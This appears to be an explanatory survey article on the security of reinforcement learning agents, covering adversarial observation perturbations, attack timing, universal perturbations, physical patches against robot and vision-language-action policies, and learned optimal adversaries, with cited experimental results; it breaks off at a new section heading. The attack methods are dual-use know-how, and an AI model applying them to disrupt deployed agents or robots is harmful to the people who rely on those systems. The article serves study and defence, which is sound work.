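# Security of reinforcement learning: which attacks carry over from classifiers and which are specific to agents

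## How does a reinforcement learning agent differ from a classifier as a target?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Agents play video games and Go, steer simulated cars and control robots, and the same kind of training is now also used on large language models. Research on the security of reinforcement learning covers what an adversary can do to such a system, during training or afterwards, and how its builders can defend it. Most of the field's ideas come from earlier work on classifiers, which are a simpler target.

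### Attacks known from classifiers

A classifier maps each input to one output, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph to the name of an object. It is trained by supervised learning, in which an algorithm fits a model to a fixed set of examples, each paired with the correct answer, or label. Practitioners usually assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that later inputs will come from the same one.

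Attackers exploit or break that assumption in several ways. An *adversarial example* is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a trained model give a wrong output. *Poisoning* means tampering with what a model learns from. For example, a spammer who gets junk mail labelled as legitimate makes the next version of the filter worse. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign. In *model theft*, the attacker queries a model and trains a copy on its answers. *Privacy attacks* recover facts about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record. An attack is *white-box* if the attacker has the model's parameters and *black-box* if not. Black-box attacks are often nearly as effective because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input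 that fools a substitute model built by the attacker tends to fool the target too.

Most of these attacks reached reinforcement learning after a delay. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, pair each attack on agents with an older one on classifiers. Adversarial inputs date from 2004 for spam filters and 2017 for agents. Poisoning that stops a model from learning its task dates from 2012 for classifiers and 2017 for agents, backdoors from 2017 and 2020 respectively, and model theft from 2016 and 2021. They conclude that the attacks on agents are adaptations, though not straightforward ones. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, had made the stronger claim that agents inherit the weaknesses of classifiers and have others of their own. The standard model of an agent's task helps show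 where these additional weaknesses could come from.

### The loop between agent and environment

At each time step the environment is in a *state* s, for example the positions of all the cars on a road and the colours of the traffic lights. The agent receives an *observation* of that state, which may be noisy or incomplete, and chooses an *action* a. The environment then returns a *reward* r and moves to a new state s′.

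A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, describes this mathematically. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a reward function R(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent cannot see the whole state, the model also needs a probability for each observation. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat this partially observable version as the general case, since real sensors rarely capture the whole state.

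The agent's *policy* π is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. Training aims to maximise the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The *value function* V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π, and Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows π from then on. The *Bellman equation* ties neighbouring values together. In words, the value of a state is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. In symbols:

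V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ]

Many algorithms estimate V or Q with a neural network and adjust the estimates until the two sides of the Bellman equation roughly agree. Others adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable if they led to high returns.

An image classifier can be described as a reinforcement learning agent whose episodes last one step. The image is the state, the label is the action, and the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. A one-step agent should therefore have every weakness that a classifier has when it makes a decision.

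Agents also differ in where their training data come from. In *online* reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own data by acting, and many algorithms store old experience in a replay memory and train on random batches from it. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed log of past interactions. *Imitation learning* uses no rewards. The learner copies an expert's actions from demonstrations, and the simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning with the expert's actions as labels.

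Language models fit the same frame, with the prompt as the state, the response as the action and the model as the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method it is named after, RLHF, into three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic checker, such as an answer key, a set of rules or a suite of software tests (*Sparsity Curse*, 2026). RLVR has become the dominant way to train reasoning models after their initial training on text, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several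 responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest of their group.

### Where an attacker can reach the loop

An attacker can manipulate a classifier in use one input at a time. A reinforcement learning agent's loop can be attacked at more points, listed here for a self-driving car. Several of the examples come from Behzadan and Munir.

| Channel | What the attacker alters | Example | Closest thing in a classifier |
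|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | What reaches the policy, while the world stays as it is | A laser blinds a camera | The input |
| Actions | The command on its way to the environment | A hijacked actuator turns left on the command "right" | The output |
| Rewards | The number that the learner receives | False GPS signals, if the reward depends on distance to the destination | The label, loosely |
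| Transition dynamics | How the environment gets from one state to the next | Oil on the road lengthens the braking distance | None |
| Logged data or demonstrations | Stored experience or an expert's examples | An intruder edits the replay memory between training sessions | The training set |
| Weights | The policy's parameters, or the code that produces them | A supplier ships a doctored model | The weights |
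| Other agents | The behaviour of someone else in the environment | Another driver makes manoeuvres chosen to confuse the car | None |

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) breaks each time step into four exchanges and traces what tampering at each one affects. Changing the state itself, for example by moving an obstacle, affects the observation, the reward and the next state. A false observation directly affects only the agent's choice of action, which then affects the reward and the next state. A substituted action also affects the reward and the next state. A false reward changes only the number the agent receives. Reward tampering therefore does its damage during training and is harmless against a policy that has finished learning and does not read its rewards.

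Attacks on the dynamics also vary in how often the attacker intervenes. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes adversaries that alter the environment at every step from methods that draw one set of altered parameters, typically once per episode. The second kind often gives more plausible shifts, because a road is more likely to be slippery all day than to turn slippery just as a car brakes.

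### Three structural differences

A reinforcement learning agent differs from a classifier in three ways that matter for security. Its errors persist because each action changes the next state, its training data depend on its current policy, and it learns from rewards and estimated values rather than correct answers.

Errors can do more harm in an agent than in a classifier because their effects can persist. A classifier that errs on 1% of inputs makes two mistakes on average over 200 inputs, and its accuracy stays the same throughout. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps, in a task where any error is fatal, survives 200 steps with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. If an error instead leaves the agent lost, so that every step from then on is wasted, the agent wastes about 114 of the 200 steps on average.

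*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this picture of a learner that never recovers to explain a classic bound. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's states, its total reward over T steps can fall short of the expert's by an amount that grows as εT², whereas with independent predictions the shortfall would grow as εT. The growth can be quadratic because the policy was trained only on states the expert visited, and one mistake can take it to a state the expert never reached.

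That bound is a worst case, though. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also proves a smaller one, uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is the error rate on the states the learner visits. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. With u = 3, the agent above incurs at most 6 more units of cost than the expert over 200 steps.

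Many environments tolerate some wrong actions. A car that drifts slightly in its lane can steer back, and a paddle that twitches while the ball is far away loses nothing. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of leaving its course at each step and, once off it, returns with probability r per step. In the long run it spends a fraction 0.01/(0.01 + r) of its time off course, which is about 2% if r is one half, 17% if r is one twentieth, and all of its time if r is zero. The loop between agent and environment can therefore dampen an attack as well as amplify it, and the policy's error rate, which is the same in all three cases, does not by itself determine which happens.

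A forgiving environment is not always enough, either. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied systems in which disturbances die away exponentially fast if left alone. They proved that a smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations can still, in some such systems, suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. In their simulation of one such system, random control inputs eventually did better than the cloned policy. The policy's own corrections destabilised a system that would otherwise have settled. (Sufficiently varied demonstrations remove the problem, and with discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, the growth is at most polynomial.)

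A language model's mistakes can also persist by making its later answers worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same arithmetic as above. If steps are independent and errors are never corrected, a model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has an even chance of finishing 693. They tested the independence assumption by asking models to keep a running sum of numbers from a dictionary and planting mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record held, the worse the models did on later turns. This happened even with larger models, but not with models that reasoned before answering, which suggests that a policy can be trained to recover from errors as well as to avoid them.

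All these calculations concern errors that occur without an attacker, at times nobody chooses. An attacker can choose when the agent errs, and in a task with a few critical steps, that could matter more than a high error rate.

Poisoning an online agent differs from poisoning a classifier because the agent's policy affects its training data. A supervised learner's dataset is fixed, so defenders can look for a shift in its distribution. Behzadan and Munir point out that an online agent's data shift even without an attack, as the agent explores, improves and reaches new states. A detector that flags any shift would therefore raise constant false alarms. An attacker who alters the policy early may also change the data the agent collects later, without tampering with them directly. But an agent that keeps exploring may also gather clean data that contradict what the attacker taught it. Offline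 agents are closer to classifiers in this respect because they don't collect new data during training, so a poisoned policy can't affect later data and exploration can't correct it.

RLHF and RLVR fall in between, because developers usually fix the prompts in advance but the model writes the responses it learns from. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) notes that in GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt if every response in the group earns the same reward. A prompt's usefulness therefore depends on the current policy and may change during training.

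Finally, a label gives a classifier the right answer, while a reward only measures how well an agent did, often long after the decision that mattered. A chess program may receive no reward until the game is over. Value-based algorithms deal with this delay by training on their own estimates, so the training target for one state includes the estimated value of the next. A false reward can therefore change the values of earlier states. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an extra reward of 1 at one state raises the value of a state that reliably leads there in five steps by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, even though nobody tampered with any reward in between.

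This also makes attacks harder to spot. Someone who suspects that an image dataset is poisoned can check an image against its label, but a log of states, actions and rewards doesn't record the correct actions. Many policies also act partly at random even after training, so one odd action is weak evidence of an attack. In RLVR, the checker may have an answer key, but it only grades the model's response and doesn't supply a better one. A response that passes a flawed test also earns the same reward as a correct one.

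## Do adversarial examples work against trained policies?

Adversarial examples do work against trained policies, and the method hardly changes. A policy network scores actions much as an image classifier scores labels, so an attacker can use tools developed for classifiers to alter the policy's observations. It is less obvious how the attacker would gain access to those observations, and how much harm a changed action does.

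### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest of these tools, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let x be an input, y its correct label and J(θ, x, y) the loss, a number that grows as a network with parameters θ does worse on that example. The gradient ∇x J gives the change in the loss per small change in each pixel. FGSM moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

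η = ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

The network then receives x + η instead of x. The whole attack takes one gradient calculation.

Tiny changes to each input are enough because their effects add up. Suppose part of a network adds up n inputs with weights of size m. FGSM changes each input by ε, with signs chosen so that all n changes push the sum in the same direction, and the sum moves by εmn. A typical Atari agent reads the last four frames of the game at 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. With ε = 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the sum moves by about 28m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the sum by about 0.17m. Careful experiments therefore include random noise as a control, to check that the policy isn't fragile to any disturbance.

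A policy has no correct label to use as y. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the policy's preferred action, a*, assuming that a well-trained policy usually chooses well. The loss becomes −log π(a*|x), and FGSM makes a* less probable.

Deep Q-networks (DQNs) need one more step. A DQN estimates the value Q(x,a) of each action and always takes the highest. A tiny change in the input usually leaves that choice as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues got round this by converting the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

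π(a|x) = e^Q(x,a) / Σ_b e^Q(x,b)

They used the softmax only to compute the perturbation. The agent under attack still took its highest-valued action.

### The first results, on Atari games

Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and with two algorithms that adjust the policy directly, TRPO and A3C. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept at most three of the best, and averaged each result over ten episodes.

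They also tried three definitions of a small change. The original FGSM limits how much each pixel can change (the ℓ∞ norm). A limit on the perturbation's ordinary length (the ℓ2 norm) lets the attacker change sensitive pixels more than others. Under a limit on the sum of all changes (the ℓ1 norm), the attacker does best by changing a few very sensitive pixels. At ε = 0.001, the ℓ1 limit allows the attacker to turn about 28 of the 28,224 pixel values from black to white.

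Performance fell significantly in every game and under every training algorithm. In many cases, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by at least half. The ℓ1 attacks did the most damage for a given ε. In one Pong frame, the ℓ1 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. DQN policies were more vulnerable than the others, especially to ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

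### Transfer to policies the attacker has never seen

Huang and colleagues suggested that black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the target policy, might fail against reinforcement learning agents. Agents gather their own training data, so two agents with different starting weights or algorithms can go through different states and might come to rely on different features of the screen.

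They tested two such attackers. One knew the game, the training algorithm and the network's architecture, and trained a substitute policy from different starting weights. The other didn't know the algorithm and trained its substitute with a different one. Attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but for most games, perturbations made on a policy trained with a different algorithm still cut returns significantly, especially at larger ε. With the ℓ1 norm, these perturbations were nearly as effective as white-box attacks for most combinations of game and algorithm. So gathering its own data doesn't give an agent much protection.

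Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a perturbation from a single random frame of one game and added it to every frame of another. Korkmaz used two slower methods that search for the smallest change that alters the action, Carlini–Wagner and an elastic-net variant that concentrates the change on fewer pixels. In the table, an impact of 0 means that the agent scored as well as usual, and 1 means that it scored as badly as if it had chosen the worst action at every step.

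| Game under attack | Random noise | Carlini–Wagner, from another game | Elastic-net, from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The elastic-net perturbations transferred to all six games, but the Carlini–Wagner ones did no better than noise in three of them. Perturbations from an ordinary CrazyClimber policy also worked on policies trained to resist attack, with an impact of 0.55 in RoadRunner and 0.66 in Pong. Korkmaz concluded that the games share "non-robust features", which are patterns that help in choosing actions but that tiny changes can disturb. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the same finding as a sign that policies learn an approximately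 linear structure, which fits the explanation Goodfellow and colleagues gave for classifiers. Perturbations can transfer between tasks, but the evidence comes from one family of games and one family of training algorithms (DQN and its variants), and success depends heavily on how the attacker computes the perturbation.

### What access the attacker needs

All of these attacks alter only the agent's observations. At ε = 0.001, the change is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Huang and colleagues point out that the altered and original frames are identical once converted to that format. The change is therefore invisible, but it would also be lost if the frame were stored as an 8-bit image before reaching the policy. The attacker has to edit the frame after any such conversion, probably inside the agent's own software.

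In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Xiao, Peng and colleagues said that an attacker could not carry out any of their observation attacks physically. They suggested that an attacker might instead gain access through malware in the image-processing software or by tampering with a wireless link between robot and computer. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) assumes that the attacker has compromised battlefield sensors and also has the policy's parameters. Someone with that much access may have simpler ways to do harm.

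FGSM is also hard to use in real time because it computes a perturbation from all the frames in the agent's input, and by the time the last frame arrives, the agent has already stored the earlier ones. To perturb those, the attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory, and an attacker who can do that doesn't need adversarial examples. The computation itself is fast enough. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) reports that FGSM takes 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds per input in Pong, where roughly 16 milliseconds are available between frames.

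One attack uses a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on almost any input, an idea that also comes from image classifiers. The attacker records one episode and keeps the states in which the choice of action matters most. An algorithm goes through these states and, wherever the current pattern fails to change the agent's action, adds the smallest change that does, keeping the total within a size limit ε. It stops when the pattern changes the agent's action in 95% of the states. Computing a pattern for Pong before the attack took between 11 seconds and about two minutes. Adding it to a frame during the attack took 0.027 milliseconds.

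One version of the attack added the same pattern to every frame, so it worked regardless of which frames the agent had stored. At ε = 0.01, this and the other attacks tested destroyed the performance of nearly every agent in three Atari games. A DQN that normally won every point at Pong (+21) fell to about −20. Random noise had no significant effect.

Universal perturbations may be easier to find for simple games than for photographs, because a game's frames resemble one another. Tekgul and Marchal also tested a cruder method, which averages the gradients over a few early frames. On Atari it was about as effective as their single-pattern attack, but on a standard set of varied photographs it fooled a classifier at most 30% of the time, against 78% for the more careful method. An attacker can also prepare a separate pattern for each action and so choose what the agent does, as in the CopyCAT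 attack described in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024). According to that survey, universal patterns are usually less effective than ones made for each input.

More recent attacks need less information about the victim. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker starts with recordings of the task being done safely, not necessarily by the victim. The attacker uses them to build a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraints, then uses both to choose a perturbation at each control step. The attack doesn't require the victim's parameters or any test queries, but the attacker must be able to read and change observations before they reach the policy.

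### Robots and physical patches

Recent work has moved from Atari games to robot arms, whose policies often learn by imitation. Imitation learning helps the attacker, who can use the demonstrator's actions as the labels in the loss.

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) computed universal perturbations against five imitation algorithms in simulation. They allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 256, far more than Huang and colleagues needed. One target was Diffusion Policy, a widely used method that produces actions by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Its success rate fell from 100% to 47% at lifting a cube, from 97% to 0% at moving a can, and from 96% to 1% at fitting a square nut onto a rod.

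Perturbations transferred unevenly between algorithms. On the nut task, perturbations made against Diffusion Policy cut the success rate of plain behaviour cloning to 4%, compared with 64% under random noise. Perturbations made against the other four algorithms left Diffusion Policy with a success rate of 87% to 93%, compared with 96% under noise. On the cube task, transferred perturbations had little effect on most policies. All five algorithms used the same type of image encoder, which may have helped the perturbations transfer.

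An attacker can avoid breaking into a robot's software by printing a pattern, called a patch, and leaving it where the robot's cameras will see it. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) designed such patches for diffusion-based policies, and later work applies them to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed patches that disrupt the match between a model's internal representations of the image and of the instruction. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches meant to steer the robot towards an action the attacker chooses whenever a patch is in view.

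Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested how well one patch works on robots it was not designed for. They optimised a 25-centimetre square against a single policy, FastWAM, to push the network's internal activity just before it outputs an action as far as possible from normal. During optimisation they simulated perspective, lighting and objects that hide part of the patch. They then put the patch under an object the robot had to handle and ran 400 simulated trials for each policy. The table gives success rates for whichever of their two patches worked better on average.

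| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to design the patch) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50% |
| π₀ | 93% | 76.25% | 26% |

Any unfamiliar square does some harm, particularly to FastWAM, but the optimised pattern does much more, even to the four policies its designers did not use to create it. Placement also matters, as success rates were between 50.5% and 91% when the same patch was elsewhere on the table. When Liu and colleagues moved it under the second object in two-object tasks, only 7 of 300 attempts succeeded, and in 265 of the 293 failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. A stationary patch can therefore disrupt one chosen part of a task. Printed versions also disrupted a real robot.

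### How much carries over

Attacks borrowed from classifiers have ruined the performance of agents in Atari games and robot policies in simulation, but some researchers think they suit agents badly. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, write that such attacks fail to target agents effectively because they ignore how a task unfolds over time and perturb every part of the state indiscriminately. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes much the same criticism. Given the Atari and robot results, "fail" is too strong if taken literally, but FGSM only tries to make the preferred action less likely, regardless of which action replaces it or what happens next.

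A wrong action may not reduce an agent's return, so Korkmaz judges a perturbation by how much the return falls. By that measure, a cruder attack sometimes does better. In JamesBond, a fresh elastic-net perturbation for every frame had an impact of 0.10, while one computed from a random frame and reused throughout had an impact of 0.61. The fresh perturbations pushed the agent towards a different action each time, while the reused one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

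The form of the actions also matters. Tekgul and Marchal attacked simulated walking robots, whose actions are continuous quantities rather than choices from a list, so there were no Q-values for separate actions to use. They instead lowered the agent's estimate of the state's value, which does not always change what the agent does, and they needed ε of at least 0.2 for an effective attack.

The single-step attack can thus make a policy choose a different action with almost no changes, and it transfers between models much as it does for classifiers. It is less reliable at making an agent fail, because the damage also depends on the task and on how the wrong actions combine.

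## What does an attacker gain by planning over many steps?

An attacker who plans ahead can do the same damage while altering fewer observations, or more damage with perturbations of the same size. Planning means working out which wrong action to cause and when, because some wrong actions reduce the agent's reward little or not at all.

### Choosing when to attack

In Pong, the agent's actions hardly matter while the ball is far from its paddle. *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) used this to reduce the number of frames an attacker has to alter. The victim was an A3C agent, which learns a value estimate alongside its policy. The attacker calculated this estimate for every frame and added an FGSM perturbation (ε = 0.001) only when the estimate exceeded 1.4, a sign that the agent was close to winning a point. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode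 and was very effective, while altering every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode, did much less harm.

Kos and Song also calculated a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the next nine, which worked as well as calculating one for every frame. An attacker can therefore calculate perturbations rarely, but has to apply them to the right frames.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested timing on five Atari games. An episode of L steps has 2^L possible sets of steps to attack, far too many to search, so they used a simple rule. The attacker measures how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

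c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s)

The attacker acts only when c(s) reaches a threshold, and then tries to make the agent take the action with the lowest probability under π. (For a DQN, π is again a softmax of the Q-values.) On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered scores as much as attacking all of them.

However, c(s) measures the policy's confidence, which is only a rough guide to how much the choice of action matters. A policy can put nearly all its probability on one action when the choice makes no difference, or spread it evenly when one of the actions would be disastrous.

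### Luring the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer agents to a particular state. The attacker first trains a model that predicts future frames of the game from a sequence of actions. The attacker then samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the target, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. Finally, the attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the new state.

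The experimenters chose targets by taking random actions from some point in a game and recording the resulting state. In three of the five games, the attack steered the agent to such targets within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the attacker's predictions of the game were less accurate. Those predictions limited the attack, since the agents themselves were easy to fool. Because the targets were arbitrary, the experiment shows that an attacker can control where an agent goes, but not that it can always find a reachable state that is disastrous.

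A classifier offers no equivalent, because its outputs don't determine its next input.

### The state-adversarial MDP

These attacks are heuristics, and a different attack within the same budget might do more harm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the strongest attack precisely. Their *state-adversarial MDP* adds an adversary ν to an ordinary MDP. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the agent a false state ν(s), chosen from a permitted set B(s). For images, B(s) might contain every image within ε of the real one. The agent takes action a with probability π(a|ν(s)), but the environment continues from s.

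For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of each state satisfies a version of the Bellman equation. The right-hand side applies this operator to a value function V:

(𝓛V)(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

The false state ŝ appears only inside the policy, while the rewards and transitions depend on the true state s. The minimum represents the adversary choosing the false state that is worst for the agent, counting both the immediate reward and all later ones. Each application of 𝓛 multiplies the error in V by at most γ, so repeating it from any starting guess converges on the worst-case values. FGSM, by comparison, does not use R, P or V.

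Finding the strongest adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem. If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary can treat the agent as part of the environment. The adversary's state is the true state s, its action is the choice of ŝ, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The next state follows the probabilities

P̂(s′|s,ŝ) = Σ_a π(a|ŝ) P(s′|s,a)

The attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, so there is a best adversary that doesn't need to randomise. An attacker can look for it with any standard training algorithm.

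### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with three states arranged in a circle, S₁ → S₂ → S₃ → S₁. At each step the agent either stays or moves on. It earns 1 for moving on from S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states at any time.

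Without an attack, the best policy is to leave S₁ and then stay put. The adversary can defeat this policy by showing the agent S₂ when it is in S₁, and S₁ when it is in any other state. An agent in S₁ then stays there and gets no reward. An agent in S₂ or S₃ keeps moving, also without reward, until it reaches S₁ and stays there.

| Policy | Values of S₁, S₂, S₃ without an attack | Values under the strongest attack |
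|---|---|---|
| Move on in S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The last three policies ignore their observations, so false observations cannot change their behaviour. The five remaining deterministic policies all earn nothing under attack. A policy that stays with probability 0.9 whatever it observes does better than one that chooses between the two actions with equal probability. Its values from the three states are about 61, 66 and 63.

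In an ordinary MDP, for any randomised policy there is a deterministic policy that does at least as well from every state. The example shows that this can fail under attack, since neither "always stay" nor "always move on" does as well as flipping the coin from all three states.

The other result is that there may be no optimal policy among those that are stationary (the same at every step) and Markovian (based only on the current observation). An optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy from every state. It must earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, as "always stay" does, so it must always stay there. It must also earn something from S₁, so it must have some chance of moving on when the observation is S₁. But then the adversary can show S₁ to an agent in S₂ or S₃ and sometimes make it leave.

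The example is extreme because the adversary can show the agent anything, which makes observations worthless. If B(s) contains only states similar to s, the agent can still learn something from what it sees. In a finite problem like this one, there is a best stationary policy for any given starting state, but there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. Let d be the largest change in action probabilities that any permitted false state can cause, measured as total variation distance (0 for no change, 1 for a complete change). The attack then lowers the value of any state by at most αd, where

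α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] max |R|

This bound motivated a training penalty on changes in the policy's behaviour, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while no attack can reduce the total discounted reward by more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if d is below about 0.5%.

### Training an adversary

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) apply the theory in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* by training a neural network as the adversary. Training requires no access to the victim's parameters or gradients, but it does require repeatedly altering the victim's observations and measuring the rewards that follow.

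In tests on simulated walking robots, a four-legged robot called Ant normally scored 5,687. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268 by making the robot more or less stop. With the same limit on perturbations, the trained adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk in the wrong direction.

One attack targeted an agent that had no neural network, only a table of the best action in each square of a small grid. The adversary could show the agent a neighbouring square instead of its true one, which was enough to send it into a trap repeatedly. Part of an agent's vulnerability can therefore come from its plan, for example if it walks close to traps because it trusts its observed position. Making a neural network less sensitive to changes in its input wouldn't remove that part. A policy that also used past observations and actions almost eliminated this adversary's effect.

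An adversary of this kind is hard to train on images, because each of its actions is a whole perturbed image. PA-AD, the method introduced in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), splits the task in two. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning how to change the victim's behaviour, and an "actor" uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that causes that change. If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the director picks a target action, and the actor runs much the same targeted attack as it would on a classifier. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director's task is far smaller than choosing thousands of pixel values. Sun and colleagues proved that the best director still produces the strongest attack within the budget, provided that the actor solves its part exactly.

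The table gives average scores for DQN agents over 1,000 episodes. The one-step column shows scores under the most damaging of four attacks that choose each perturbation separately. One of the four is the attack that Huang and colleagues used.

| Game | ε | No attack | Best one-step attack | 2021 adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
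| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

PA-AD did the most damage in every game, although its lead in Seaquest is far smaller than the variation between episodes. The 2021 adversary barely worked on images with the same amount of training. The two were closer on the walking robots, whose observations are short lists of numbers. PA-AD cut the Ant robot's score to −2,580, but the 2021 adversary cut HalfCheetah's further, to −660 against PA-AD's −356.

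One of the one-step attacks pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value. Q^π includes future rewards, but only those the agent would expect if it followed its normal policy afterwards. The attack therefore chooses each perturbation as though it were the last, and misses actions that do harm only if another attack follows.

The Atari perturbations are again smaller than one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so an attacker who plans still has the problem of where to insert them. PA-AD also requires the victim's parameters and practice episodes against the victim.

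### Altering actions instead

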